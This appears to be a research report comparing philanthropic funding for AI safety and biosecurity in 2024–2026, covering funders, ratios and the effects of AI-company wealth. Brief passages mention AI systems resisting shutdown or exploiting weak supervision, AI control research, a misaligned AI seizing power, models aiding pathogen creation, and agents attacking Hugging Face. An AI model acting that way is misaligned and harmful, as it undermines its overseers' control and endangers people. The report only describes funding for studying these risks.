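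Some of that jump comes from a change in what the AI figure covers. Coefficient Giving's totals for 2024 and 2025 include "fieldbuilding", such as courses and fellowships, and some of those grants are labeled "Global Catastrophic Risks", which the counting rule keeps separate from AI. The technical grants alone are a safe minimum for AI. Under the counting rule, the ratio of AI to biosecurity grants was therefore probably between 1.5 and 5.6 to 1 in 2024, and between 2.4 and 5.4 to 1 in 2025. Technical AI grants alone more than tripled in 2025, growing faster than biosecurity grants.

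*AI safety funder bulletin* adds up the 226 grants publicly listed for 2025 under Coefficient Giving's AI fund and its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund, and gets about $400 million. That is more than the official AI total, probably because the Opportunities fund also pays for work on other risks.

The lists undercount biosecurity grants. The published lifetime total rose by only about $70 million between February 2024 and March 2026, although Coefficient Giving says it committed $95 million in 2024 and 2025. Late publication may explain part of the difference. Open Philanthropy warned in its review of 2024 that its database was becoming less accurate because the database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15 per cent of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed that year.

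*Historical EA funding data* reported that Open Philanthropy's AI funding had risen while its funding for other catastrophic risks had stayed about level compared with the previous five years. A reader then calculated that the database might be missing as much as half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Biosecurity commitments doubled that year, so the apparent lack of growth outside AI was probably due to the missing entries.

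Shared grants have a similar effect over short periods. One page of the Good Ventures database lists 20 awards from August and September 2024. Four labeled only as AI total $2.1 million, and one labeled only as biosecurity is worth $250,000, which puts AI ahead by 8.5 to 1. The $5.1 million grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, also on that page, has both labels. Counting it as AI raises the ratio to 29 to 1, while counting it as biosecurity puts biosecurity ahead by 2.5 to 1.

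### A forecast from 2022

In July 2022 Grilo extended his trend line and predicted that Open Philanthropy would award $105 million for AI in 2025. Users of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, expected $70.4 million. The actual total was more than three times Grilo's figure and about five times the Metaculus forecast. Grilo forecast $170 million for 2030, a level Open Philanthropy had almost reached by 2024.

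Grilo counted only grants labeled AI, so his figure should be somewhat lower than a total that includes fieldbuilding. But his forecast was still too low, because technical research alone received $157 million.

The forecast was also very uncertain. Grilo's published slope and its standard error imply a 95 per cent prediction range for 2025 of zero to about $230 million. Even the top of that range is well below $351 million. The range assumes that annual totals scatter evenly around the line, which is doubtful when one grant to Georgetown could dominate a year's total. More importantly, a line fitted to 2015–2021 could not account for ChatGPT, which came out four months after he published the forecast.

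### Why the AI programme grew

ChatGPT made AI risk a public issue, and governments took it up within a year. In 2023 Britain held an AI Safety Summit, the American government issued an executive order on AI, and Chinese and American scientists met for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Open Philanthropy said in its review of the year that its grantees had contributed to all three. It also revised its priorities after the upheavals of 2022 and decided to expand its work on catastrophic risks.

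American political interest then faded. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before releasing a model. The Senate's 2023 AI forums led to no meaningful legislation. An organised lobby against safety regulation had also appeared. Berger, by then Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive, wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of the opposition by overreaching.

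But Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) lists greater political appetite for advocacy as one reason donors had more to choose from. Both accounts can be true, since campaigners may want more money when legislation is failing. AI grants outside technical research rose from about $122 million in 2024 to $194 million in 2025.

Technical research grew faster and made up $111 million of the $183 million increase. Berger attributed this partly to researchers being able to study the behaviour they had long predicted in real models. They had expected that an advanced system might resist being switched off or take advantage of weak human supervision, and could now look for early signs of this, try a remedy and test it again. In 2016 Karnofsky's biggest reservation about AI was that technical work done too early might prove useless. By early 2025 Open Philanthropy's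 staff thought a lack of money and people was holding the research back more than a lack of promising ideas.

The increase in 2025 also looks large because technical spending was low in 2024. Berger called that year's rate "too slow" and said Open Philanthropy was now catching up. It had struggled to hire senior specialists, and earlier technical grants had disappointed its staff, who did not revise their view quickly enough as AI improved. In 2024 the manager of the technical grants moved to tracking AI capabilities, and Open Philanthropy failed to find an experienced outsider to replace her. Peter Favaloro took over late in the year and built a new team.

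Favaloro's team published a call for research proposals in early 2025, setting out the directions it most wanted to fund. It planned to award at least $40 million within a few months, and simplified the approval of these grants to speed up decisions. The team's technical grants for the year totaled $157 million across more than 200 awards, an average of less than $800,000. Not all of that came from the call, but Berger credited the call with much of the increase.

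Earlier grants had helped produce the applicants. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student-run project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Its first cohort had five fellows. By early 2026 it ran several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, accepted 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reported that more than 80 per cent of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security.

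More money was available as well. In early 2025 Berger called it an open question whether Open Philanthropy should advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because powerful AI might be close. Money from other donors more than doubled that year, to over $200 million across all causes.

These explanations all concern AI and don't account for the doubling of biosecurity grants from $30 million to $65 million. One relevant change was that Emily Oehlsen, who became Open Philanthropy's president, took charge of biosecurity in mid-2024 and of AI in early 2025. This put both programmes under one executive, whereas in the early years Karnofsky had been much closer to AI than to biosecurity.

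### The smaller funds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund favoured AI even more strongly than Open Philanthropy did. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns $29.4 million (86 per cent) of the fund's $34.2 million in 2025 recommendations to AI, $2.6 million (7.5 per cent) to biosecurity, $2.1 million to organisations with mixed work and $161,000 to other catastrophic risks. AI received about 11.5 times as much as biosecurity. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives a slightly higher total of $34.92 million.

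The analyst had to judge what each organisation did and admitted to not being an expert on most of them. The analysis therefore includes minimum and maximum figures, which put the ratio between about 10 to 1 and 14 to 1. It considers only each organisation's work in the previous two years, because many past grantees had switched mainly or entirely to AI. Some of the growth in AI funding therefore came from existing organisations switching to AI.

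Twelve people recommended grants for the round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they worked in a main track and two special tracks, Freedom and Fairness. Biosecurity had no track of its own. The priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the grants, also help explain the result. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches among the measures he wants to support.

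Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy are harder to divide between AI safety and biosecurity. The bulletin estimates that the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $3 million to AI safety in 2025, a rough figure because the fund had not published a payout report for a long time. It puts Longview's AI money at $60 million, based on a Longview statement about money it directed in 2025. That amount was more than twice the 2024 amount, and some of it may have gone to other risks. The bulletin covers only AI, so it has no biosecurity figure for either funder.

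Founders Pledge reports that in 2023 its members gave $84 million to projects it recommended, or 53 per cent of everything they donated. That money went to a wide range of causes, so the total does not show how members divided their giving between AI and biosecurity. Treating it all as catastrophic-risk funding would greatly exaggerate the charity's part in either field.

Sentinel Bio doesn't present this difficulty, because it funds only biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) lists it among a handful of grantmakers active in pandemics or AI risk, alongside Coefficient Giving, Longview and others. Such a specialist is valuable to groups working on vaccines or clean air partly because its budget cannot move to AI in response to the news.

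AI safety had many more funders than biosecurity. In the bulletin's 2025 figures, seven funders other than Coefficient Giving gave roughly $150 million to AI safety, excluding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to other causes. That is more than double Coefficient Giving's entire biosecurity total for the year, though some of the money may be counted twice because funders also give through one another.

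### Why funders put AI first

Staff at Open Philanthropy thought AI much more likely than biology to cause an existential catastrophe, one that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra, who had managed its technical AI grants until the previous year, put the risk at about 20 to 30 per cent from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology. She had largely taken the biological figure from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the head of the biosecurity programme, so it mostly reflected the judgement of a biosecurity specialist rather than an AI specialist, though both worked for the same funder.

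Short timelines made the case for AI grants more urgent. Berger had spent most of his career at Open Philanthropy on global health and American policy, and had at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. For several years he half expected progress to slow. By March 2026 he saw rapid progress as the default and acknowledged that people with shorter timelines had predicted better than he had. In 2025 Zabel, who had argued for biosecurity in 2017, began leading a team that plans for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years.

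A third reason was that AI could make biological attacks easier. In its October 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving pointed out that leading models outperformed human experts on some virology tasks relevant to creating new pathogens. It cited a survey in which specialists and superforecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months, models had reached some of those capabilities.

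The danger that AI could help an attacker cause a pandemic is a reason to fund both AI safety and biosecurity. A donor can pay for tests that show which models could help an attacker, or for masks and detectors that would limit the harm whoever caused the outbreak. In 2024 Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million on measuring what AI agents can do, including some tests of whether they can help create pandemics. It classifies that money as AI spending. AI grants justified by biological risk therefore tend to widen the recorded gap between the two causes, even when they are meant to prevent a pandemic.

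Coefficient Giving's October appeal aimed to persuade wealthy people to give to AI safety, so it naturally made the strongest case it could. It compared AI safety with climate change, which received about 20 times as much philanthropic money, but not with biosecurity. The published reasons explain why AI deserved more money than before, but not why $65 million was the right amount for biosecurity in 2025, rather than half or twice as much.

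### Why they still paid for biosecurity

*How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* estimates that donors spend around $1 billion a year on biosecurity, broadly defined, including about $370 million from the Wellcome Trust and $330 million from the Gates Foundation. Most of the money goes to vaccine development, disease surveillance and research into how pathogens cause illness. Funders associated with effective altruism supply about 4 per cent of the total, but the author guesses that they provide more than 80 per cent of philanthropic money aimed specifically at catastrophic biological risk.

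The author spent no more than 40 hours on the estimate and thought it could be wrong by a factor of two or three, even before allowing for disagreement about what counts as biosecurity. The author gave the 80 per cent figure in reply to a reader's question and was not hugely confident in it. One reason to believe it is that the main institutions working on extreme pandemics outside the movement, such as the Johns Hopkins centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also received money from Open Philanthropy.

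Snyder-Beattie's team had a fairly concrete four-part plan for using more money: protective equipment such as reusable rubber respirators, buildings that keep pathogens out of the air, detection systems that don't have to be set up for a particular pathogen, and drugs or vaccines that scientists can develop quickly. Entries on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity list fit the last part, including $2.3 million for the drug company Exscientia to develop compounds that activate one of the body's antiviral defences, and $427,900 for the University of Utah to work on drugs against henipaviruses, the family that includes Nipah. In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving (2026) again cited AI's potential to help attackers as a reason for such work.

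A newer danger was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and natural predators might not be able to control their numbers. An Open Philanthropy grantee, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, worked with more than 30 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, on a warning in the journal *Science* in December 2024 and a 300-page technical report. Nobody had made mirror bacteria, so persuading scientists not to create them could remove much of the risk at modest cost. Such early, inexpensive prevention is rarely possible in AI, where companies are already spending heavily on the technology that safety advocates worry about.

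### Cotra's case for moving people

Despite the estimates of 20 to 30 per cent and 1 to 3 per cent, Cotra thought a number of generalists working on AI safety and policy should probably move to biosecurity. She used "generalists" to mean people who are good at operations, analysis, writing or getting things done, rather than specialists in machine learning.

She argued that AI was far more important overall, but that biosecurity was more neglected and had plenty of fairly straightforward work that could remove a large part of the problem, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing sterilisation technology. In AI, especially outside technical research, she thought it was harder to find such work or to know whether it was helping. She suggested that moving to biosecurity would suit people with a background in engineering or the physical sciences, and those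 who wanted to solve technical problems with clear feedback, and that a biology degree mattered less than they might assume.

Cotra was talking about where people should work, and did not recommend moving grants from AI to biosecurity. Money and staff can be scarce in different places. Snyder-Beattie's programme could not fund the new organisations it was trying to start until someone was willing to run them. Berger said of grantmaking in general that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder, and by then the grants were far above the funding bar. A capable manager might therefore achieve a great deal by moving to biosecurity, even if an extra dollar there would not.

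Readers questioned the comparison of risks, and one asked whether the 1 to 3 per cent included biological disasters in which AI played a part. Cotra believed it included people using AI to design a weapon and releasing it, deliberately or by accident, but not a misaligned AI using a biological weapon to seize power. Biological defences could also help against such an AI, so she thought her comparison understated the importance of biosecurity, though not by a huge amount, because an AI might seize power in other ways.

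The same reader objected that work on AI could also shape how good the future is if humanity survives. Cotra agreed that this was a strong reason to stay in AI for people who cared about it and suited the work. But most generalists in the field were trying to prevent an AI takeover or ordinary misuse, and she thought it fair to compare those aims directly with preventing a pandemic. Another reader doubted that biology posed an existential risk because the scenarios people offered seemed implausible. Someone cited mirror life in reply.

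Cotra said that biosecurity was outside her expertise and that she had not thought deeply about the question beyond what she wrote. Her post is better evidence of how a well-informed AI grantmaker saw the two fields than of how large the biological risk is.

### What ratio the risk estimates would justify

A simple calculation shows how far neglectedness can offset a difference in risk. Suppose each doubling of a cause's funding does the same amount of extra good (logarithmic returns). If a cause has weight w and already receives x dollars, the total good is proportional to w × ln(x). The value of the next dollar is then proportional to w ÷ x, so doubling the cause's funding halves the value of the next dollar.

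Money is best split so that the next dollar does equal good in both causes. If w is a cause's weight and x is its funding, then w ÷ x must be the same for AI and biosecurity, so the money should be divided in the same ratio as the weights. If the causes are equally tractable, using the midpoints of Cotra's ranges as weights gives an AI-to-biosecurity ratio of 25 ÷ 2, or 12.5 to 1.

Coefficient Giving actually gave 5.4 times as much to AI as to biosecurity in 2025. At equal tractability, its next AI dollar would have done about 2.3 times as much good as its next biosecurity dollar. Under the formula, AI would have received $385 million of the year's $416 million and biosecurity $31 million, less than half of what biosecurity got. On these numbers, neglectedness alone does not justify moving money towards biosecurity.

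If each weight is multiplied by a tractability factor, a ratio of 5.4 to 1 would be justified if biosecurity were about 2.3 times (12.5 ÷ 5.4) as tractable as AI. This means that the same proportional increase in funding would have to remove 2.3 times as large a share of the biological risk as of the AI risk. Cotra gave no number, but her remark that straightforward work could greatly reduce the problem suggests that she thought biosecurity was more tractable.

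The result changes a lot within the ranges she gave:

| AI risk and biological risk | AI to biosecurity ratio at equal tractability | Tractability advantage biosecurity needs to justify 5.4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 3% | 6.7 to 1 | 1.2 times |
| 25% and 2% | 12.5 to 1 | 2.3 times |
| 30% and 1% | 30 to 1 | 5.6 times |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's ratio of AI to biosecurity funding, about 11.5 to 1, is close to what the formula gives for the middle estimates, without assuming that biosecurity is much more tractable. The match is probably a coincidence, since the fund's recommenders judged applications one at a time.

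The best ratio also depends on how quickly returns diminish. In 2016 Karnofsky roughly guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If that holds at every scale, returns diminish more slowly than logarithmic ones, which gives more reason to concentrate money on the larger risk. For risks of 25 and 2 per cent, the best ratio then rises to about 37 to 1, and biosecurity would have to be nearly four times as tractable as AI safety to justify 5.4 to 1.

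Strictly, x should include everyone's money, since a grant does less good in a field that other donors already fund well. The sources allow only a very rough estimate. Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies that AI safety received between $450 million and $750 million in 2024, and the biosecurity survey implies perhaps $50 million a year for catastrophic biological risk. That would make the ratio between 9 and 15 to 1, close to the formula's recommended ratio. But if even a tenth of ordinary biosecurity philanthropy also helps against the worst pandemics, biosecurity's total triples to $150 million and the ratio falls to between 3 and 5 to 1. Including government spending would lower it further.

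The value of an additional dollar varied even within AI. Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that it could typically offer outside donors AI grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grant. Good Ventures passed over some strong projects, and policy groups often needed money from donors with different politics or from different countries. The middle estimate of the difference between AI and biosecurity, a factor of 2.3, falls within that range.

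Coefficient Giving did not use a formula like this to set the two budgets. Berger said its traditional approach was to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes between them, and that it still faced some choices where giving one fund more meant giving another less. With nearly every budget rising, he wanted staff to spend less time on such trade-offs and more on creating organisations that could use large sums well.

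## A larger biosecurity programme and money from AI companies, 2026

In roughly the first eight months of 2026, Coefficient Giving committed more than $150 million to biosecurity, over twice as much as in all of 2025. It also expected its AI grants for the year to pass $1 billion. Founders and employees of AI companies had promised far larger sums to charity, but very little of that money seems to have reached either field by December.

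### The call for biosecurity proposals

In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving invited anyone, including people it had never funded, to propose biosecurity projects. It expected its whole biosecurity programme, including this call, to direct more than $100 million that year (*Request for Proposals*, 2026). All the programme's published grants up to March 2026 totalled a little over $260 million.

AI was the main reason for the hurry. In announcing the call, Coefficient Giving (2026) argued that AI could help malicious people develop new biological weapons, and that more capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to do harm. Well-meaning scientists could also cause a catastrophe, for example by creating mirror bacteria. In a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, the biosecurity team warned that there might be little time left to reduce the risk of engineered threats.

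The call had four priorities:

| Priority | Aim | Examples of possible projects |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission suppression | Keep people from breathing in pathogens | Stockpiles of respirators for essential workers; air cleaners made with household cloth |
| Technical safeguards and governance | Prevent terrorists, states or AI agents from acquiring powerful biological weapons | Tests of whether AI models can help experts with dangerous new pathogens; better screening of DNA orders |
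| Policy and advocacy | Help governments prevent and prepare for biological catastrophe | Campaigns for DNA-screening laws; international talks on mirror life |
| Field-building | Bring capable people into the field | Fellowships for computational biologists; help finding a co-founder |

Respirators and air-cleaning equipment suit a programme that expects to have little time, because people can make and store them before anyone knows what the pathogen is. Developers usually can't make a vaccine until the pathogen appears. The effects of respirators and clean air also multiply. If air filters remove 90 per cent of the particles in a room and a respirator lets through 1 per cent of the rest, the wearer breathes in a thousandth of the original dose. Coefficient Giving wanted reductions on that scale partly because of mirror bacteria, which might spread through the environment so thoroughly that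 avoiding infected people would offer little protection.

The 2026 call's priorities left out much of what the programme had funded before. Applicants proposing detection or quickly developed drugs, which make up half of Snyder-Beattie's four-part plan, were now much less likely to succeed, as were those proposing far-UVC light or rapid diagnostic tests. SecureBio's sequencing work, the Pretoria study and Sherlock's tests would all have fallen outside the call's core. Coefficient Giving would still consider outstanding proposals on these subjects and could fund existing grantees separately, but its focus had moved towards barriers against infection and control of the technology.

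The priority on technical safeguards also led the biosecurity team to become more involved in work on AI models. It wanted "rule-in" tests, in which a positive result would be convincing enough to make a company or government act. It also wanted people to attack AI companies' safeguards to find weaknesses, and to measure how quickly freely downloadable models were catching up on skills useful for making weapons. In 2025 Open Philanthropy had labelled SecureBio's tests of AI models as AI grants. If the biosecurity team paid for similar tests under its own label in 2026, some of biosecurity's recorded growth came from work that would previously have counted as AI safety.

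It is unclear how much money Coefficient Giving awarded through the call. Applications closed on 11 May. Coefficient Giving aimed to reply by the end of June and expected a full investigation to take another month or two, so the first awards were probably made in July or August. By early September the programme had exceeded its $100 million forecast by at least 50%, but Coefficient Giving published only the total and did not say which grants, if any, had come from the call.

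### Larger and faster AI grants

The same September account of Coefficient Giving's work named four AI grants, together worth at least $308 million, and no biosecurity grants. The largest, up to $160 million, went to Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 and led by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Berger called this the funder's biggest grant for technical AI safety.

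Resolution works on the theory of alignment and on experiments to test it. Its staff think AI systems can now do useful theoretical work, and want to use them to find either stronger reasons to trust a powerful system or evidence that such trust is unjustified. Resolution must pay for computing power for this work as well as salaries, which it sets well above those of most non-profits because AI companies compete for the same people.

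Only $108 million of the grant was unconditional, though that alone was more than any yearly total for biosecurity before 2026. The other $52 million depended on successful hiring and on how much computing power Resolution turned out to need, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The unconditional part included a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

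Coefficient Giving was to give more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are untrustworthy. Epoch AI's renewal was worth $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

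To speed up decisions, Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations and required only one person besides the grantmaker to approve a typical grant, fewer than before. It also encouraged strong grantees to ask for more. It did this partly because it thought AI wealth might soon bring many more donors into these fields. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money that let them start growing in 2026 could be worth more than the same amount in 2028.

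Some of the work still had nobody to do it. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reported that funders received no promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to support. Its examples included policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI companies from theft. In September 2026 the funder launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, which it hoped would attract employees of the leading AI companies, among others. The spring call in biosecurity had likewise suggested a scheme to match co-founders and help them start organisations, so both programmes were looking for founders, who were scarce.

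### The ratio in 2026

Coefficient Giving probably gave between four and seven times as much to AI as to biosecurity in 2026, similar to the 2025 ratio of 5.4 to 1. The estimate is rough because the AI figure is a full-year forecast, while the biosecurity figure covers only about eight months. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars and shows how the ratio changes under different assumptions.

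| Assumption | AI | Biosecurity | AI to biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more biosecurity grants after early September | 1,000 | 150 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Biosecurity grants continue at the same monthly rate | 1,000 | 225 | 4.4 to 1 |
| The same, leaving out Resolution's conditional money | 948 | 225 | 4.2 to 1 |
| The same monthly biosecurity rate, but AI reaches $1.25 billion | 1,250 | 225 | 5.6 to 1 |

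With AI at $1 billion, biosecurity would have needed about $185 million to match its 2025 share. That was $35 million more than it had in early September, or about two months of grants at its earlier rate. Biosecurity may therefore have gained slightly on AI, but both starting figures are minimums, and either could have been considerably higher.

A few decisions could also change the ratio substantially. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in 2026. Redwood's and Epoch's awards count here as at least $138 million, but spread over their terms they come to about $58 million a year. The terms of the biosecurity grants are not public, so annual spending cannot be compared fairly. As in 2024 and 2025, the AI total includes some fieldbuilding grants that the counting rule would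 leave out.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, became a possible major funder of both fields in 2026. It planned to invest at least $1 billion "over the next year", according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). The money was to go to life sciences, the economic effects of AI, AI resilience and other programmes it had yet to announce. The foundation made the commitment partway through 2026, so some of the spending could fall in 2027.

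Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme, which covers biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on children. In biosecurity, the foundation wanted better ways to detect, prevent and limit outbreaks, whether natural or made possible by AI. Its model-safety work was to include independent tests, industry standards and basic research.

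Coefficient Giving manages biosecurity and AI safety as separate programmes, whereas the OpenAI Foundation put them under one heading and did not publish how it would divide the money between them. Even 6.5 per cent of the $1 billion would give biosecurity $65 million, as much as Coefficient Giving gave it in 2025. But under the counting rule, an award labelled only "AI resilience" would count towards neither cause, even if it paid for pathogen detectors.

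The OpenAI Foundation's early grants mostly served other purposes. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation's first $100 million for life sciences was meant to help treat and prevent diseases such as Alzheimer's. Another $50 million went to American community organisations through the People-First AI Fund. In August and September the foundation announced projects on health data, voice technology, forecasts for small farmers and civil society. It also appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He was advising Open Philanthropy on AI when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI.

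None of these was a biosecurity grant. OpenAI did support the Nuclear Threat Initiative's plan for an international system to share information about biological threats from AI, but Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* names the company rather than the foundation as the donor. The grant is therefore not good evidence of how the foundation will divide its money.

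In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to support a new AI Biosecurity Lab in Britain, an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money. OpenAI offered £100 million in computing and credits for its models, and Anthropic offered up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help, according to the government text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. At the exchange rate in Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, the companies' promises come to about $268 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's lifetime biosecurity total in March. That comparison overstates the companies' support, because the lab cannot pay its staff or build an air filter with credits, and providing them may cost the companies much less than the stated value.

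### What Anthropic's owners have promised

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The company, its seven founders and its other employees have all promised to give to charity. The figures below are estimates, and all except the founders' are based on a share price of about $95.

| Source | Approximate value | What had been promised |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | 5% of Anthropic's shares |
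| Founders | $112 billion at the listing price of $83 | 80% of their own shares |
| Employees | $23 billion | Shares for charities they choose |
| Matching by Anthropic | $53 billion | Extra shares when employees give |

Anthropic proposed the Public Benefit Fund in October. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that Anthropic would own the fund outright and could add another 2 per cent of its shares each time its value rose by 50 per cent. The plan needed shareholders' approval. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says the fund then received nearly 850 million shares. Because Anthropic owns the fund, putting shares into it does not yet give charities anything.

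Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, which could make the fund less useful to policy groups in both fields. In its biosecurity call, by contrast, Coefficient Giving mentioned its support for an advocacy arm of Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that develops protection against airborne pathogens.

The founders' pledges are not binding, and their value has changed with the company's valuation. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put them at $37.8 billion, based on a valuation of $380 billion. By November the same 80 per cent pledge was worth about three times as much.

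Anthropic adds three shares for every share a long-serving employee gives, so a gift of $1 million becomes $4 million for charity. For newer employees it matches one to one, so the same gift becomes $2 million. TechCrunch's totals imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1, which would mean that roughly two-thirds of the pledged money came from employees who qualified for the higher rate. About half the company's employees took part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September.

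Many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the Associated Press reported (via KSL). The listing therefore could not have paid for many grants in 2026. Some employees already had cash, because the company had let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February.

Even after the restrictions end, a gift may take time to reach a charity. Employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants later. They cannot take the shares back, but a biosecurity laboratory or AI safety group receives nothing until the fund makes a grant. Total donations to these funds would therefore be a poor measure of spending in either field.

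Anthropic had made smaller payments and commitments of its own. It gave the city of San Francisco $50 million, which UA.News says did not come from the Public Benefit Fund, and committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on work.

### Which causes the new donors favour

Anthropic and its founders have mostly spoken about causes other than extreme pandemics. The company said its fund might, for example, help displaced workers or make direct payments to particular groups. Daniela Amodei, its president, expected more support for disease research and for sharing the prosperity AI creates, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Only a small part of disease research would count as biosecurity in this report.

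Employees seem more likely to support AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of their money would go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism. Several prominent staff have also promised at least 10 per cent of their income to charities they consider effective, and nearly 30 employees registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026. But those 30 are less than 1 per cent of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed by November, and effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare, where organisations were preparing for donations from AI employees too.

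Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* is the clearest sign of a preference for AI. It reported that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, through grants and investments. Coefficient Giving published it to recruit staff, and so had reason to stress how much money was available for them to direct. It did not say how many of these donors worked at AI companies. Still, no comparable group of donors has announced plans for biosecurity.

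Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger projected AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. One per cent of that would be $400 million, about six times Coefficient Giving's biosecurity total for 2025, so a small preference among donors for one cause could matter a great deal. The projection covers giving to every cause, though, and nobody has published a breakdown.

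Some donors had already changed their plans. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs SecureBio's detection work, reasoned that if much more money was coming the following year, ordinary donors would do more good by giving before it arrived. This follows from diminishing returns, provided the new donors fund the same projects. If they fund AI safety instead of pathogen detection, a biosecurity donor loses much less by waiting.

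### Paying for AI safety with AI shares

An AI safety organisation may need to warn the public that a model is dangerous, or ask a government to delay its release. If regulators listen, the developer's shares could fall. An organisation whose donors own those shares therefore has a financial reason to be less critical, even if no donor asks for anything.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how this could happen. The version adopted in February 2026 recommends that leading AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works there and is married to Daniela Amodei, led the policy's development. He acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profit that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations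 from people who own them.

Critics expect the new donors to favour research that companies can adopt without slowing down. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it served Anthropic's interests. As a rejected applicant, Elmore has reason to suspect the funder, which may have had other grounds for turning down a campaign group. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported the accusation.

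Coefficient Giving's planned support for Redwood is some evidence against the criticism. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Coefficient Giving later highlighted that work when it described the planned support. So a funder with ties to the industry will pay for people who examine a leading AI company. But OpenAI is a competitor of Anthropic, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen if a grantee published something damaging about Anthropic itself.

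Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. That fairly describes the money people expect, but it is less true of most grants made up to 2026, because Moskovitz's fortune came mainly from Facebook. However, the non-profit that now holds his and Tuna's Anthropic stake will have more to give away if the company's share price rises.

Control of Anthropic raises a similar concern about the Public Benefit Fund. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's prospectus as letting the founders largely run it indefinitely through a special class of share. Unless the fund's rules prevent it, the founders, whose products AI safety groups criticise, could have considerable influence over its grants. Anthropic said in October that it would publish details of the fund's governance in the following months.

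Most biosecurity work does not raise this conflict. Stockpiling respirators does not affect Anthropic's share price, and a campaign for DNA screening mainly affects other companies. But the conflict applies to the part of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity call that asks researchers to test AI models and attack their safeguards. It could also apply to the British lab if its scientists need to criticise the companies whose credits they use.

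### If AI shares fall

Nearly all of Anthropic's promised giving is in shares, so a fall in the share price would reduce its value by the same proportion. If the price halved from $95, the Public Benefit Fund's original stake would be worth about $40 billion and the employees' pledges about $11.5 billion, and Anthropic's matching shares would also lose half their value. Recipients who had already sold donated shares would keep the cash, and the fall in price alone should not lead to demands for repayment like those the Future Fund's grantees faced.

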